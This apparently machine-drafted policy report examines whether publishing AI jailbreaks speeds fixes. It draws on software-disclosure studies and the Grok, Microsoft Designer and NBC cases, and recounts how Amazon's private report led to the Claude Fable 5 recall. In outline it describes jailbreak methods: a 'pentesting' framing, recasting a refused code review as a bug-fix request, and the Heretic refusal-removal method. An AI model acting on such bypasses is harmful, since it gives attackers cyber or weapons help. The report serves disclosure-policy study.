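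A later study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws that finders had published in full with flaws that became known through more limited channels. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the possible targets, and raised the risk of a first attack after the report. According to a course summary from Temple University, the total volume of attacks did not change. Attackers concentrated on the flaw earlier and moved on sooner. This fits the burst and decline in the honeypot data and suggests that publishing everything at once mainly changes when attacks happen. Earlier attacks are still a serious problem for a defender who needs three weeks to prepare.

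### Weighing faster patches against more attacks

If publication makes a patch 2.37 times as likely on any given day, the expected wait for the patch falls to about 42% of what it was. By this rough calculation, publication leads to fewer attacks before the patch if it multiplies the daily rate of attacks by less than 2.37, and to more attacks if the multiple is higher.

The honeypot estimates fall on both sides of this threshold. The honeypots recorded an average of 0.55 attacks a day on a secret flaw. Adding the regression's 0.11 multiplies that rate by 1.2, well inside the range where publication does more good than harm. Adding the original 0.74 multiplies it by about 2.35, almost exactly the point where the effects cancel. But the average was raised considerably by November 2002, when the honeypots recorded 2.38 attacks a day on secret flaws. No later period was above 0.30. If the usual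 rate was closer to 0.1, even the corrected estimate of 0.25 would mean that publication does more harm than good. The calculation also leaves out attacks after the patch and the damage each attack does, and it combines results from two different samples, so it is only a guide to which factors matter.

The effect of publication depends mostly on how often attackers were already using the flaw. If no attackers know about it, publication can only add attacks, however quickly the vendor responds. If many already know, they learn little from publication, and it may shorten the time they have to use the flaw. The open-source maintainers' observation that different people keep finding the same bugs therefore matters a great deal for embargoes, because it suggests that attackers may already be using a flaw before it is published.

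A vulnerability can be published after a delay, rather than immediately or never. Arora and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work by Arora, Telang and Xu, who found that neither extreme was the best policy and that shortening the period before publication could push vendors to deliver patches on time. They also cite Telang and Wattal's finding that software companies lost market value when someone announced a vulnerability in their products. A vendor that expects such a loss has a reason to finish the patch before the announcement, and attackers learn nothing while the vendor works on it.

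The security researcher Eric Rescorla was more sceptical, arguing that finding flaws did not make software much better overall and that the benefits of disclosure did not outweigh its drawbacks. In his view, patching one flaw faster gains little if many similar flaws remain. This objection applies more strongly to jailbreaks than it did to software.

### What happened to AI companies named in public

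The best-known test of how publicity affects AI companies concerned accuracy rather than misuse. An audit called Gender Shades found that commercial face-analysis systems misidentified the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. It named IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese maker of Face++. In August 2018, Buolamwini and Raji repeated the test on all three and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

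All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Their overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, and those for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 points.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% |
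| Kairos | No | not measured | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | not measured | 8.7% |

In 2018, the error rate for darker-skinned women was 31.4% at Amazon and 22.5% at Kairos. Among the named companies, the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 20.8 to 1.5 points at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++. IBM cut its gap by only about half, from 34.4 to 16.7 points. The companies could not have tuned their systems to the test photographs, because the researchers had not shared them with anyone.

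The improvement is impressive, but it doesn't prove that publicity caused it. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may also have improved from a worse starting point. There were only five companies, and the researchers did not choose the additional two at random. They included Kairos because it had publicly discussed the first audit, and Amazon because police forces were using its system. Still, both companies could have read the original results, so if publicity about competitors were enough to make a company fix its own product, their error rates should have been much lower by August 2018. Naming a company seems to matter more than describing a problem its whole industry shares.

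The researchers also gave the three companies advance notice. In December 2017, they sent them the results, with the company names removed, and told them when they would publish. *The New York Times* reported the findings in February 2018. IBM responded first, releasing a new version in 66 days, and the lead researcher could present its updated results alongside the original ones when the audit came out. Microsoft and Face++ took 189 and 190 days. The audit is therefore evidence for giving private notice and then publishing on a fixed date, and IBM's response suggests that the approaching date helped prompt its fix.

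This evidence from face analysis may not fully apply to jailbreaks. Better face analysis pleased paying customers, but tighter safeguards often annoy them. Attackers also had little use for the news that a system misclassified certain faces, so the researchers could name companies without weighing the risk of helping anyone misuse the systems.

### How long jailbreaks survive a report

Arora and his co-authors collected report and fix dates for patches from many companies, but nobody has published similar data for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that the non-disclosure agreements in bounty programmes prevent policymakers and the public from seeing how quickly developers respond. They want a clearinghouse to publish figures for each model, including how often people find jailbreaks, how severe they are and how long the fixes take.

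Developers' responses to reported vulnerabilities vary widely. OpenAI fixed vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of CAISI reporting them. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply. The Spokesman-Review reported in spring 2026 that researchers at the security firm LayerX had found Claude would attack a computer network if they said they were "pentesting", or testing the network's defences with a simulated attack. The loophole was still open weeks after they told Anthropic about it.

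Anthropic had a reason to leave the loophole open, because real penetration testers type the same sentence and blocking it might also stop companies from testing their own networks. According to The Spokesman-Review, AI companies sometimes leave a loophole alone because they calculate that weak guardrails help defenders as well as attackers. LayerX's chief executive, Or Eshed, predicted that a large number of attacks would eventually force them to reconsider. Counting the days until a fix would misrepresent this case, because a developer that leaves a jailbreak open may have decided that the behaviour is acceptable, whereas a vendor that leaves a software bug unrepaired is usually late.

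FAR.AI's comparison of four models offers some indirect evidence about the effect of publication. All its attacks used publicly documented techniques, so the four developers had the same opportunity to prepare, yet only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resisted them. Publication was evidently not enough to make every developer act. It may have helped Anthropic and OpenAI, since developers can turn a published technique into training examples for a classifier, but the comparison cannot show how the two would have done without it.

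The Spokesman-Review reports that some people who find new jailbreaks keep them secret so that AI companies won't fix them before they can be used. These people have a direct interest in how long a jailbreak lasts, and they expect exposure to shorten its life. They may be wrong, so this is only weak evidence that publication speeds up fixes, but it agrees with the software studies. Their secrecy also means that the jailbreaks circulating openly are probably not the best ones.

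### Do attackers use published jailbreaks?

There is good reason to think that malicious users bypass safeguards, but much less evidence about where they learn how. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks in hacking and that Boko Haram has had training in jailbreaking. They add that some former Boko Haram members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. They mention both cases briefly, as reasons for urgency, and don't describe the techniques or where they came from. The cases therefore support the claim that dangerous people want jailbreaks, but they don't establish that a researcher's publication supplied one or that the models' answers were useful.

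Monitoring by developers has produced firmer evidence of misuse. The Spokesman-Review reports that Anthropic's monitoring revealed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to try to break into roughly 30 companies and government agencies. Such a team could probably have found its own way past the safeguards. If Shevlane and Dafoe are right about who benefits from publication, the attackers to worry about are less skilled, and they are also less likely to appear in a developer's public account of a major operation.

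Attackers don't necessarily need a new publication, because many jailbreaks are already easy to find online and discovering one can be cheap. In 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 to get harmful answers from six AI models. Their prompts, which focused on misinformation, worked every time on chatbots from Meta and DeepSeek and more than 80% of the time on those from Google and OpenAI. Another post about a weakness this easy to exploit adds little to what attackers can do, but publishing a jailbreak that took weeks of expert work would add much more.

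Evidence that criminals are using a jailbreak does not by itself show that the jailbreak made their crimes easier. The honeypot researchers counted attempts but knew nothing about losses, and most figures on jailbreaks have a similar gap. A test that records a "success" whenever the model stops refusing may be counting vague or wrong answers. An attacker running malicious code will find out fairly quickly whether it works, but someone following instructions for a chemical weapon may not find out until much later, if at all.

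Developers are better placed than the honeypot researchers to measure these effects, because every attempt to use a jailbreak on a closed model passes through the developer's servers. A developer could search its records for a published technique and count how many accounts tried it in the month before publication and the month after, and how many of the answers gave information beyond what a textbook contains. This would supply the starting rate that the software calculation lacked. Privacy commitments to customers would limit such a search, and it would miss attempts on copies of open-weight models, but even an approximate count would be better evidence than either side has now.

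### Which software results carry over to jailbreaks

The delay before the first attack almost certainly doesn't carry over to jailbreaks. In the honeypot study, attackers took weeks to exploit a published flaw, partly because somebody had to write working code. A jailbreak is often only text, which anyone can paste into a chatbot minutes after it appears. The first hours after publication are therefore much more dangerous than they were for software in 2003, and even a short embargo could prevent a good deal of misuse if the developer responds promptly.

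Publication after a fix should be safer for a closed model than for most software. Software users are slow to install patches, which gives attackers a reason to keep trying. Arora and colleagues cite work by Rescorla showing that many users had still not taken adequate precautions weeks after a warning. When Alder changes its classifier, it protects all its users at once. It also doesn't send attackers a patch to take apart, although they can still learn something by checking which prompts the model now refuses.

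That advantage depends on the fix being reasonably complete. In the economic model, a perfect repair to a closed model would immediately raise θ, the protected share, to 1. After a partial repair, an attacker may still succeed by rewording the prompt, and can use a published account of the technique as a starting point. The speed of a fix can also be misleading, because a developer could block the exact wording of a post within an hour and announce a fix while a dozen close variants still worked. Testers would have to keep trying variants after the announcement to find out how long a jailbreak lasted, and check at the same time how many legitimate requests the developer had begun to refuse.

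This second check matters because the pressure that made software vendors faster could lead AI developers to make cruder fixes. A patch for a software bug seldom takes away something that customers want. In the example of the water engineer, Alder took two weeks over a private report, but put up a broad block within a weekend of the public post. Publication succeeded by the standard of the patching study, but the block could also keep a waterworks technician from getting an answer about pump maintenance. Alder may later have to loosen the block and reopen part of the gap.

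For open-weight models, the software results give very little support for publishing a working technique. The Spokesman-Review describes a method called Heretic that largely undoes the training behind a model's refusals. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told *The New York Times*, which first published the article, that this had been very complicated a year earlier and that people could now do it from a phone. In terms of the economic model, obtaining attack code now takes almost no effort or money. Since nobody can update the copies already downloaded, publication doesn't bring an earlier fix that could offset the extra attacks.

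## What followed when journalists and campaigners published evidence of misuse?

Few people outside AI companies can count how often attackers use a published jailbreak, but company and government responses to press reports are easier to date. Three well-known cases show how much those responses vary. In January 2024, reporters linked faked images of Taylor Swift to a Microsoft tool, and in October 2025, NBC News published its tests of whether OpenAI models would give weapons instructions. In the best-documented case, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images in December 2025 and January 2026. Those images led to national blocks and several investigations, and probably helped bring about a new EU prohibition.

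### The Grok images and how researchers counted them

Grok is a chatbot built into X, Elon Musk's social network. In December 2025 his AI company, xAI, added an image-editing feature, according to CalMatters' *California orders Elon Musk’s AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026). Users could give Grok someone's photograph and a short request, and the altered version would appear on X. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports that a flood of requests to undress real women and children began on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

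Many of the reported misuses needed no jailbreak. xAI had built a "spicy mode" for explicit content and used it as a selling point, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Launches Investigation into xAI, Grok*. The reports therefore documented harm done with the model more than ways to bypass its safeguards. The evidence was on X as soon as Grok posted it, so no one had to choose between telling xAI and telling the public.

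Paul Bouchaud, of the research group AI Forensics, made an early count from 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reported that 53% showed people in "minimal attire", 81% of these showed people presenting as women, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. The percentages seem to describe images rather than posts, since California's announcement mentions an analysis of 20,000 images from the same week. If so, the 2% amounts to about 200 or 400 images, depending on whether it applies only to the images showing minimal attire or to all of them. Google's Gemini model estimated the ages, and the youngest category included 18-year-olds, who are adults.

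Larger figures followed in late January. The Decoder reported that, according to *The New York Times* and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. CCDH also estimated that Grok had made about 23,000 sexualised images of children. It classified a random sample of 20,000 images from a total of about 4.6 million and scaled up the result, so the estimate is based on roughly 100 such images in the sample. Sampling error alone could make the estimate about a fifth too high or too low, and classification mistakes could add to the error.

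*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) presents this estimate as "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse material. The method doesn't support that wording, because 23,000 is a central estimate, not a minimum, and a sexualised image does not always meet the legal definition. *California orders Musks xAI to stop sexualized deepfakes* (Anews, 2026) quotes Musk as saying he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images. His denial doesn't contradict the estimate, which includes images of children in underwear or swimwear. Regulators didn't need to establish the total, since even a few illegal images would justify asking what X had done to prevent them.

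### What xAI changed

Early on, Musk put the responsibility on users, warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X first restricted the feature on 8 January, according to The Decoder, and CalMatters reported that Grok limited image editing to paying subscribers. This probably reduced the number of images, but anyone willing to pay could still make them.

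By the middle of the month, X had blocked certain edits and stopped Grok from making pictures of people in bikinis in places where such pictures are illegal. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, welcomed these steps but said their effect was unclear. Reuters later found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users told it that the subjects had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

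X's first restriction came about a week after the flood began, which was fast compared with the software vendors in the patching studies. But X was also under pressure from Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, which had contacted it on 5 January and demanded an explanation by 9 January. The restriction came one day before that deadline. These dates don't show whether news coverage alone would have led X to act.

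*Le Monde* reported in March 2026 that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value, though this is only a suspicion. The usual argument for publishing evidence of misuse assumes that bad publicity hurts the company, but it may do less harm than usual to a company that markets itself on having few limits.

### National blocks and slow investigations

Indonesia was the first country to suspend access to Grok, according to Lokmat Times' *California Attorney General launches probe into Elon Musk's Grok* (2026), and Malaysia soon did the same. Both restored access within weeks, after X promised more safeguards. India's technology ministry wrote to X demanding a report on what it had done to stop obscene AI-generated material. Such a block takes effect quickly, but it also cuts off people who were using the chatbot for other purposes.

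Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) lists the duties at issue, including assessing the risk of illegal content before significantly changing the service, preventing people in Britain from seeing intimate images shared without consent, and removing illegal material quickly. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to block a service.

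Nine months later, in October 2026, Ofcom had still not reached a provisional view. It said it had gathered its evidence and would now decide whether X had complied with its duties on illegal content. If it thinks X has not, it must send the company its reasoning and hear a reply before making a final decision. Ofcom had also discovered during the investigation that accounts without age verification could sometimes see pornography on X, and X had changed its service in response.

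The changes to the standalone Grok app show that pressure can work where a regulator lacks legal power. Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the app because of gaps in how the Online Safety Act covers chatbots. But xAI agreed to block the app's users from generating or viewing images of real people in revealing clothes. It later stopped people with British internet addresses from making pornography with the app's image generator or having sexually explicit conversations with its "companion" chatbots. Ofcom can monitor these changes, but it may struggle to punish the company for reversing them.

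The European Commission moved almost as quickly at first. In early January it ordered X to keep all internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. On 26 January it opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), the investigation centres on whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features and sent the Commission a risk assessment before launching them. The Commission had fined X €120 million in December 2025 for other matters, including deceptive design.

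Vergnolle found that X had filed three annual risk reports without assessing Grok in any of them. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". These findings are useful to an investigator because they concern X's own documents and don't depend on estimates of how many images Grok made. Yet the investigation was still open in early December 2026. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has a separate inquiry into X over the images.

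California Attorney General Bonta announced an investigation on 14 January, citing news reports and an outside analysis as grounds. Two days later he ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing the images and gave it five days to confirm what steps it was taking, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*. He could rely on a state law against pornographic deepfakes that had taken effect two weeks earlier. The dispute over Grok reached the courts again in November, when two Democratic attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

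### From the Grok images to the EU ban

The clearest change in the law is an EU ban that has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without explicit consent. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

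The Grok scandal probably helped to bring about the ban, but it was not the only cause. The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images* traces a sequence from the complaints in January to the European Parliament's vote in June. Legislators did not have to start a new law, because they could add the ban to the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that the Commission had proposed in November 2025. Concern about "nudification" apps was also older than the scandal. Geo News' *UK banning deepfake AI nudification apps that have 'no reason to exist'* reported Britain's own plan to outlaw them, which was announced in December 2025. The Grok case is therefore better evidence that publicity can speed up a law than that publicity alone can produce one.

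A general-purpose image tool is not illegal just because someone misuses it. Under the rules quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), the provider breaks the law if it intended the system to make the prohibited material, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it and "to correct observed or reported misuse". The word "reported" gives misuse reports a legal weight they seldom have. Someone who shows a provider that its tool undresses people may also be creating evidence that the provider knew and failed to act.

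The ban may not cover everything that caused the outcry, because it concerns intimate parts and sexually explicit activities, while much of what AI Forensics counted was "minimal attire". A picture that puts a stranger in a bikini is degrading but could fall outside the ban's wording. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

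Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another prohibition before it had finished enforcing its existing rules, and the delay in the X case supports her. But the Digital Services Act concerns platforms and search engines, so a nudification app with its own website could escape most of the Act's duties. The ban applies to the tool itself, which addresses the gap Ofcom had encountered with standalone Grok.

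### Taylor Swift and Microsoft's image tool

The same kind of harm had produced a narrower response two years earlier. In January 2024, sexualised fakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X for hours and were viewed around 50 million times before X removed them, according to EUobserver's *What is Europe doing about deepfake porn?*. On 25 January, the technology news site 404 Media traced the images to a Telegram group whose members recommended Microsoft Designer, a free image generator.

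Microsoft strengthened its filters within days, and 404 Media reported on 29 January that the loopholes it had seen people use no longer worked. Microsoft said it had been unable to reproduce the explicit images and had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its filters, but had tightened them as a precaution. The link between the tool and the most widely seen pictures therefore remained likely but unproven. The story still led to a fix, perhaps because adding words to a filter took Microsoft very little effort.

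A private report had come first, though it may have concerned a different weakness. Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, said that in early December 2023 he had found a way past the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind Designer. Microsoft told him to report it to OpenAI. He then posted an open letter, which he said Microsoft's lawyers told him to take down, and on 30 January he wrote to members of Congress and to Washington state's attorney general. OpenAI replied that his technique did not bypass its safety systems. If Jones was right, two months of internal reporting achieved less than four days of press coverage, but outsiders could not tell whether he or OpenAI was right.

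Legislators targeted the people who make and share such images, and the platforms that host them. On 30 January, senators from both parties introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue. It passed the Senate that July but not the House. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Swift's case and campaigning by teenage girls whose classmates had made fakes of them both added to the pressure for that law. Neither measure would have required Microsoft to change Designer.

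### NBC News and the weapons instructions

NBC News published tests of OpenAI models on 10 October 2025. Its reporters used one simple jailbreak, which they did not publish, to ask the models for help with explosives and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The model o4-mini complied 93% of the time and GPT-5-mini 49% of the time. Two open-weight models complied in 243 of 250 attempts. GPT-5, the flagship at the time, refused all 20 requests.

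NBC put its findings to OpenAI before publishing them. The company replied that such requests broke its usage policies, that it was constantly refining its models, and that it ran challenges to find weaknesses. It did not name a specific fix, though it may have made one without announcing it. A fix would not have reached copies of the open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

No regulator appears to have acted on the story. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, but over cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). This suggests that severity alone does not determine the official response, since instructions for a chemical weapon could in principle lead to far more deaths than any image.

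### Why the responses differed

Four differences between the cases may explain the result.

| | Grok | Microsoft Designer | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Many women, and some children | One very famous woman | None |
| Law already in force | Platform laws in Britain and the EU, and a deepfake law in California | No US federal law aimed at faked intimate images | Few rules that a regulator could yet enforce |
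| Ease of checking | Anyone could look at X | The images were public, but their origin was harder to confirm | Required the unpublished jailbreak and expert knowledge |
| Fix within reach | Limit or switch off photo editing | Add text filters | Retrain hosted models; no fix for downloaded copies |

The cases differ in several of these respects at once, so they cannot show which matters most. Comparing Grok with Designer offers a clue, because both involved real women and pictures that anyone could recognise as abusive. In the Designer case in 2024, American officials had few laws to enforce and politicians wrote bills. In the Grok case in 2026, Ofcom and Bonta already had laws they could use and opened investigations within about two weeks. Visible victims seem to attract political attention, but regulators can act immediately only if existing law allows it.

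Regulators with suitable laws can also act without a scandal. In 2025, Australia's eSafety commissioner formally warned the company behind three popular nudification services, which together received about 100,000 Australian visits a month, and the company withdrew them from the country. Biometric Update's *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators* reported this along with a £50,000 Ofcom fine against the operator of another such site for inadequate age checks. The fine suggests that regulators pursue the breach they can prove under their law, even when the public is angry about something else.

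The NBC story probably suffered most from being hard to check. An official could see at once what was wrong with a Grok image, but would need a chemist to judge whether a chatbot's answer was usable, and NBC sensibly withheld the material the chemist would need. Its percentages measured how often the models complied, not how much their answers would help someone cause harm. Press exposure is a poor way to alert governments to the most dangerous findings, because responsible journalists leave out the details that would persuade an expert. The US order that took Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 followed a private report.

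All three cases are also famous, which makes them a biased sample. They involve Musk, Swift, a national broadcaster and some of the world's largest technology companies. Reporters return to a story when a government acts, but seldom when nothing happens. Less prominent loopholes, such as the one LayerX reported in Claude, may stay open for weeks without any official noticing. A fairer estimate would require following every bypass published in a given year for twelve months, whether or not it made the news. The share that led to a fix or an investigation would very likely be much lower than these cases suggest.

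## How did a private report take Claude Fable 5 off the market?

Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 on the evening of 12 June 2026, less than four days after it became available. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past the model's safeguards. Amazon reported this privately, first to Anthropic and then, through its chief executive, to the US government. Much of the public account of the next 24 hours comes from unnamed people on one side or the other, who disagree about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to act.

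### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It had told the government several times that the launch was coming and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. A week before the launch, President Trump had signed an executive order telling agencies to set up a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release. Anthropic welcomed the order but launched Fable before the system existed, as reported in The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offered Fable to its customers at launch and advertised the model's safeguards as strong.

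On Wednesday 10 June, the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator publicly claimed to have got past those safeguards. Anthropic denied it, and no official appears to have reacted. The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for mandatory testing of frontier models by qualified outsiders, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

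Amazon's researchers were also testing Fable 5, and their technique got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Herrera and Nolan (2026) write in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. Kahn (2026) says in *‘Fix this code’* that it is unclear exactly when Amazon did so.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a call with White House officials about an unrelated matter. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that he brought up his team's finding, and that the officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day. He described the jailbreak but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. According to Axios, Amazon shared its report with officials that night, and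 at least five other companies called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning. Axios doesn't name the companies or explain what they knew.

On Friday 12 June, administration officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, one of them told Axios. A source at Anthropic said that on a 1 p.m. call the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter imposing export controls arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Some accounts place the 90-minute deadline in the letter instead of the call. If the Anthropic source is right, the deadline had passed nearly three hours before the letter arrived. The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump had approved the decision, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon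 researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

Anthropic complied but objected. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it argued that a narrow potential jailbreak was no reason to recall a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop every frontier developer from releasing new models.

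### Why a rule about foreign nationals shut out everyone

Lutnick required a licence before any foreign person could use the models, whether abroad or in the United States, but he did not order Anthropic to switch them off. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals. A passport check would not have been enough, because the rule exempts lawful permanent residents, who hold foreign passports. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff, possibly including researchers the company needed to fix the safeguards. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

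The obvious alternative to a full shutdown was to verify users' identities. Techzine wrote that Anthropic was either not yet able to do this or unwilling. A Wired report reproduced in AI News' *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy* (2026) said that sorting users by nationality would be difficult without invading their privacy. The worldwide suspension was therefore Anthropic's choice of how to comply, but it is hard to see what else it could have done in one evening.

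### Doubts about the legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it now needs an export licence. The department had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called this letter's breadth unprecedented.

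Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the rule invoked in the letter concerns military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but Lutnick applied it to foreign nationals from everywhere. He did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. According to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*, he also did not mention cybersecurity, even though that was the reason officials gave reporters.

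The essay's other objection is that giving someone access to Fable 5 may not be an "export". A deemed export requires a "release" of technology. Fable 5's users get answers but never see its weights, the numbers that make up the model, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on a large number of Fable's answers, a practice called distillation. But the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make sharing Fable's answers one.

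Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more willing to defend the order and called its legal authority plausible. Some of a model's answers could count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to develop controlled attack software. This is a reason to block those answers, but it justifies blocking all foreign access only if the model's safeguards can't block them, which was in dispute. Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill extending export law to remote access from abroad. Its members evidently thought existing law did not cover such access.

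Congress and the courts had little time to review the controls. On 18 June, Rep. Sam Liccardo and three colleagues from both parties wrote to Lutnick (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026), asking for his legal authority, technical evidence and criteria for restoring access. A legal technology company sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

### Was it a jailbreak?

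The fullest public account of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security, co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer and gave her the paper privately, so her account is expert but not independent. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to fix it. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the fixes.

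Amazon's technique fits the usual definition of a jailbreak, since Fable 5 refused a request in one form and supplied much of the same information in another. Moussouris says in a post that it is not a bypass, because defenders need a model that can find a flaw, repair it and check the repair. However, the same post describes the paper as being about "guardrail bypass techniques". Anthropic later acknowledged that the technique reached a behaviour inside the safety margin.

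Her better argument is that the safeguards should never have blocked this work, which makes the finding a minor jailbreak at most. But the White House adviser David Sacks, quoted by Rozenshtein, described it as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Neither Amazon nor the government has published anything to support that description.

### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic gave other models the tasks in Amazon's report. It found that many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the single exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results.

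Outside experts agreed that such abilities were common. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter to Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, published on Sunday 14 June. The number of signatories grew from 76 to more than 100. They argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws and writing exploits but not uniquely so, and that taking the best tools away from defenders was dangerous while rivals were advancing quickly. The signatories knew from daily experience what other models could do, but according to Moussouris they had not read Amazon's paper, so their letter was not an independent check of its findings.

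An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, so the official may have been less worried about the answers Amazon obtained than about what else the same safeguards might be blocking. Haiku's ability to write the same exploit shows that Amazon's answers provided little uplift, but someone who developed the technique further might still have obtained more.

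Stamos addressed this possibility in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). He said that nobody could hand Fable the whole Linux kernel and ask for all its security bugs, and that Amazon was not claiming otherwise. He added that only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic also says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos. These statements are the best evidence available and they favour Anthropic, but an independent test would be stronger evidence.

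### Did Anthropic refuse to act?

Sacks wrote on X that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), senior officials told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of asking for cooperation, and that Bessent had told Amodei he was making a bad decision. Sources on Anthropic's side say the company had no earlier warning of a national security threat and was given only 90 minutes to respond. Anthropic said in a statement that the government had provided only verbal evidence.

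These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Both sides say that Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was, and neither claims that it agreed to take the model down before the letter arrived, so in that sense it did refuse. But Anthropic had fewer options than Sacks implied. It announced a retrained classifier on 30 June, 18 days after the ultimatum. No developer could have trained and tested one in an hour and a half, so Anthropic could meet the deadline only by withdrawing the model.

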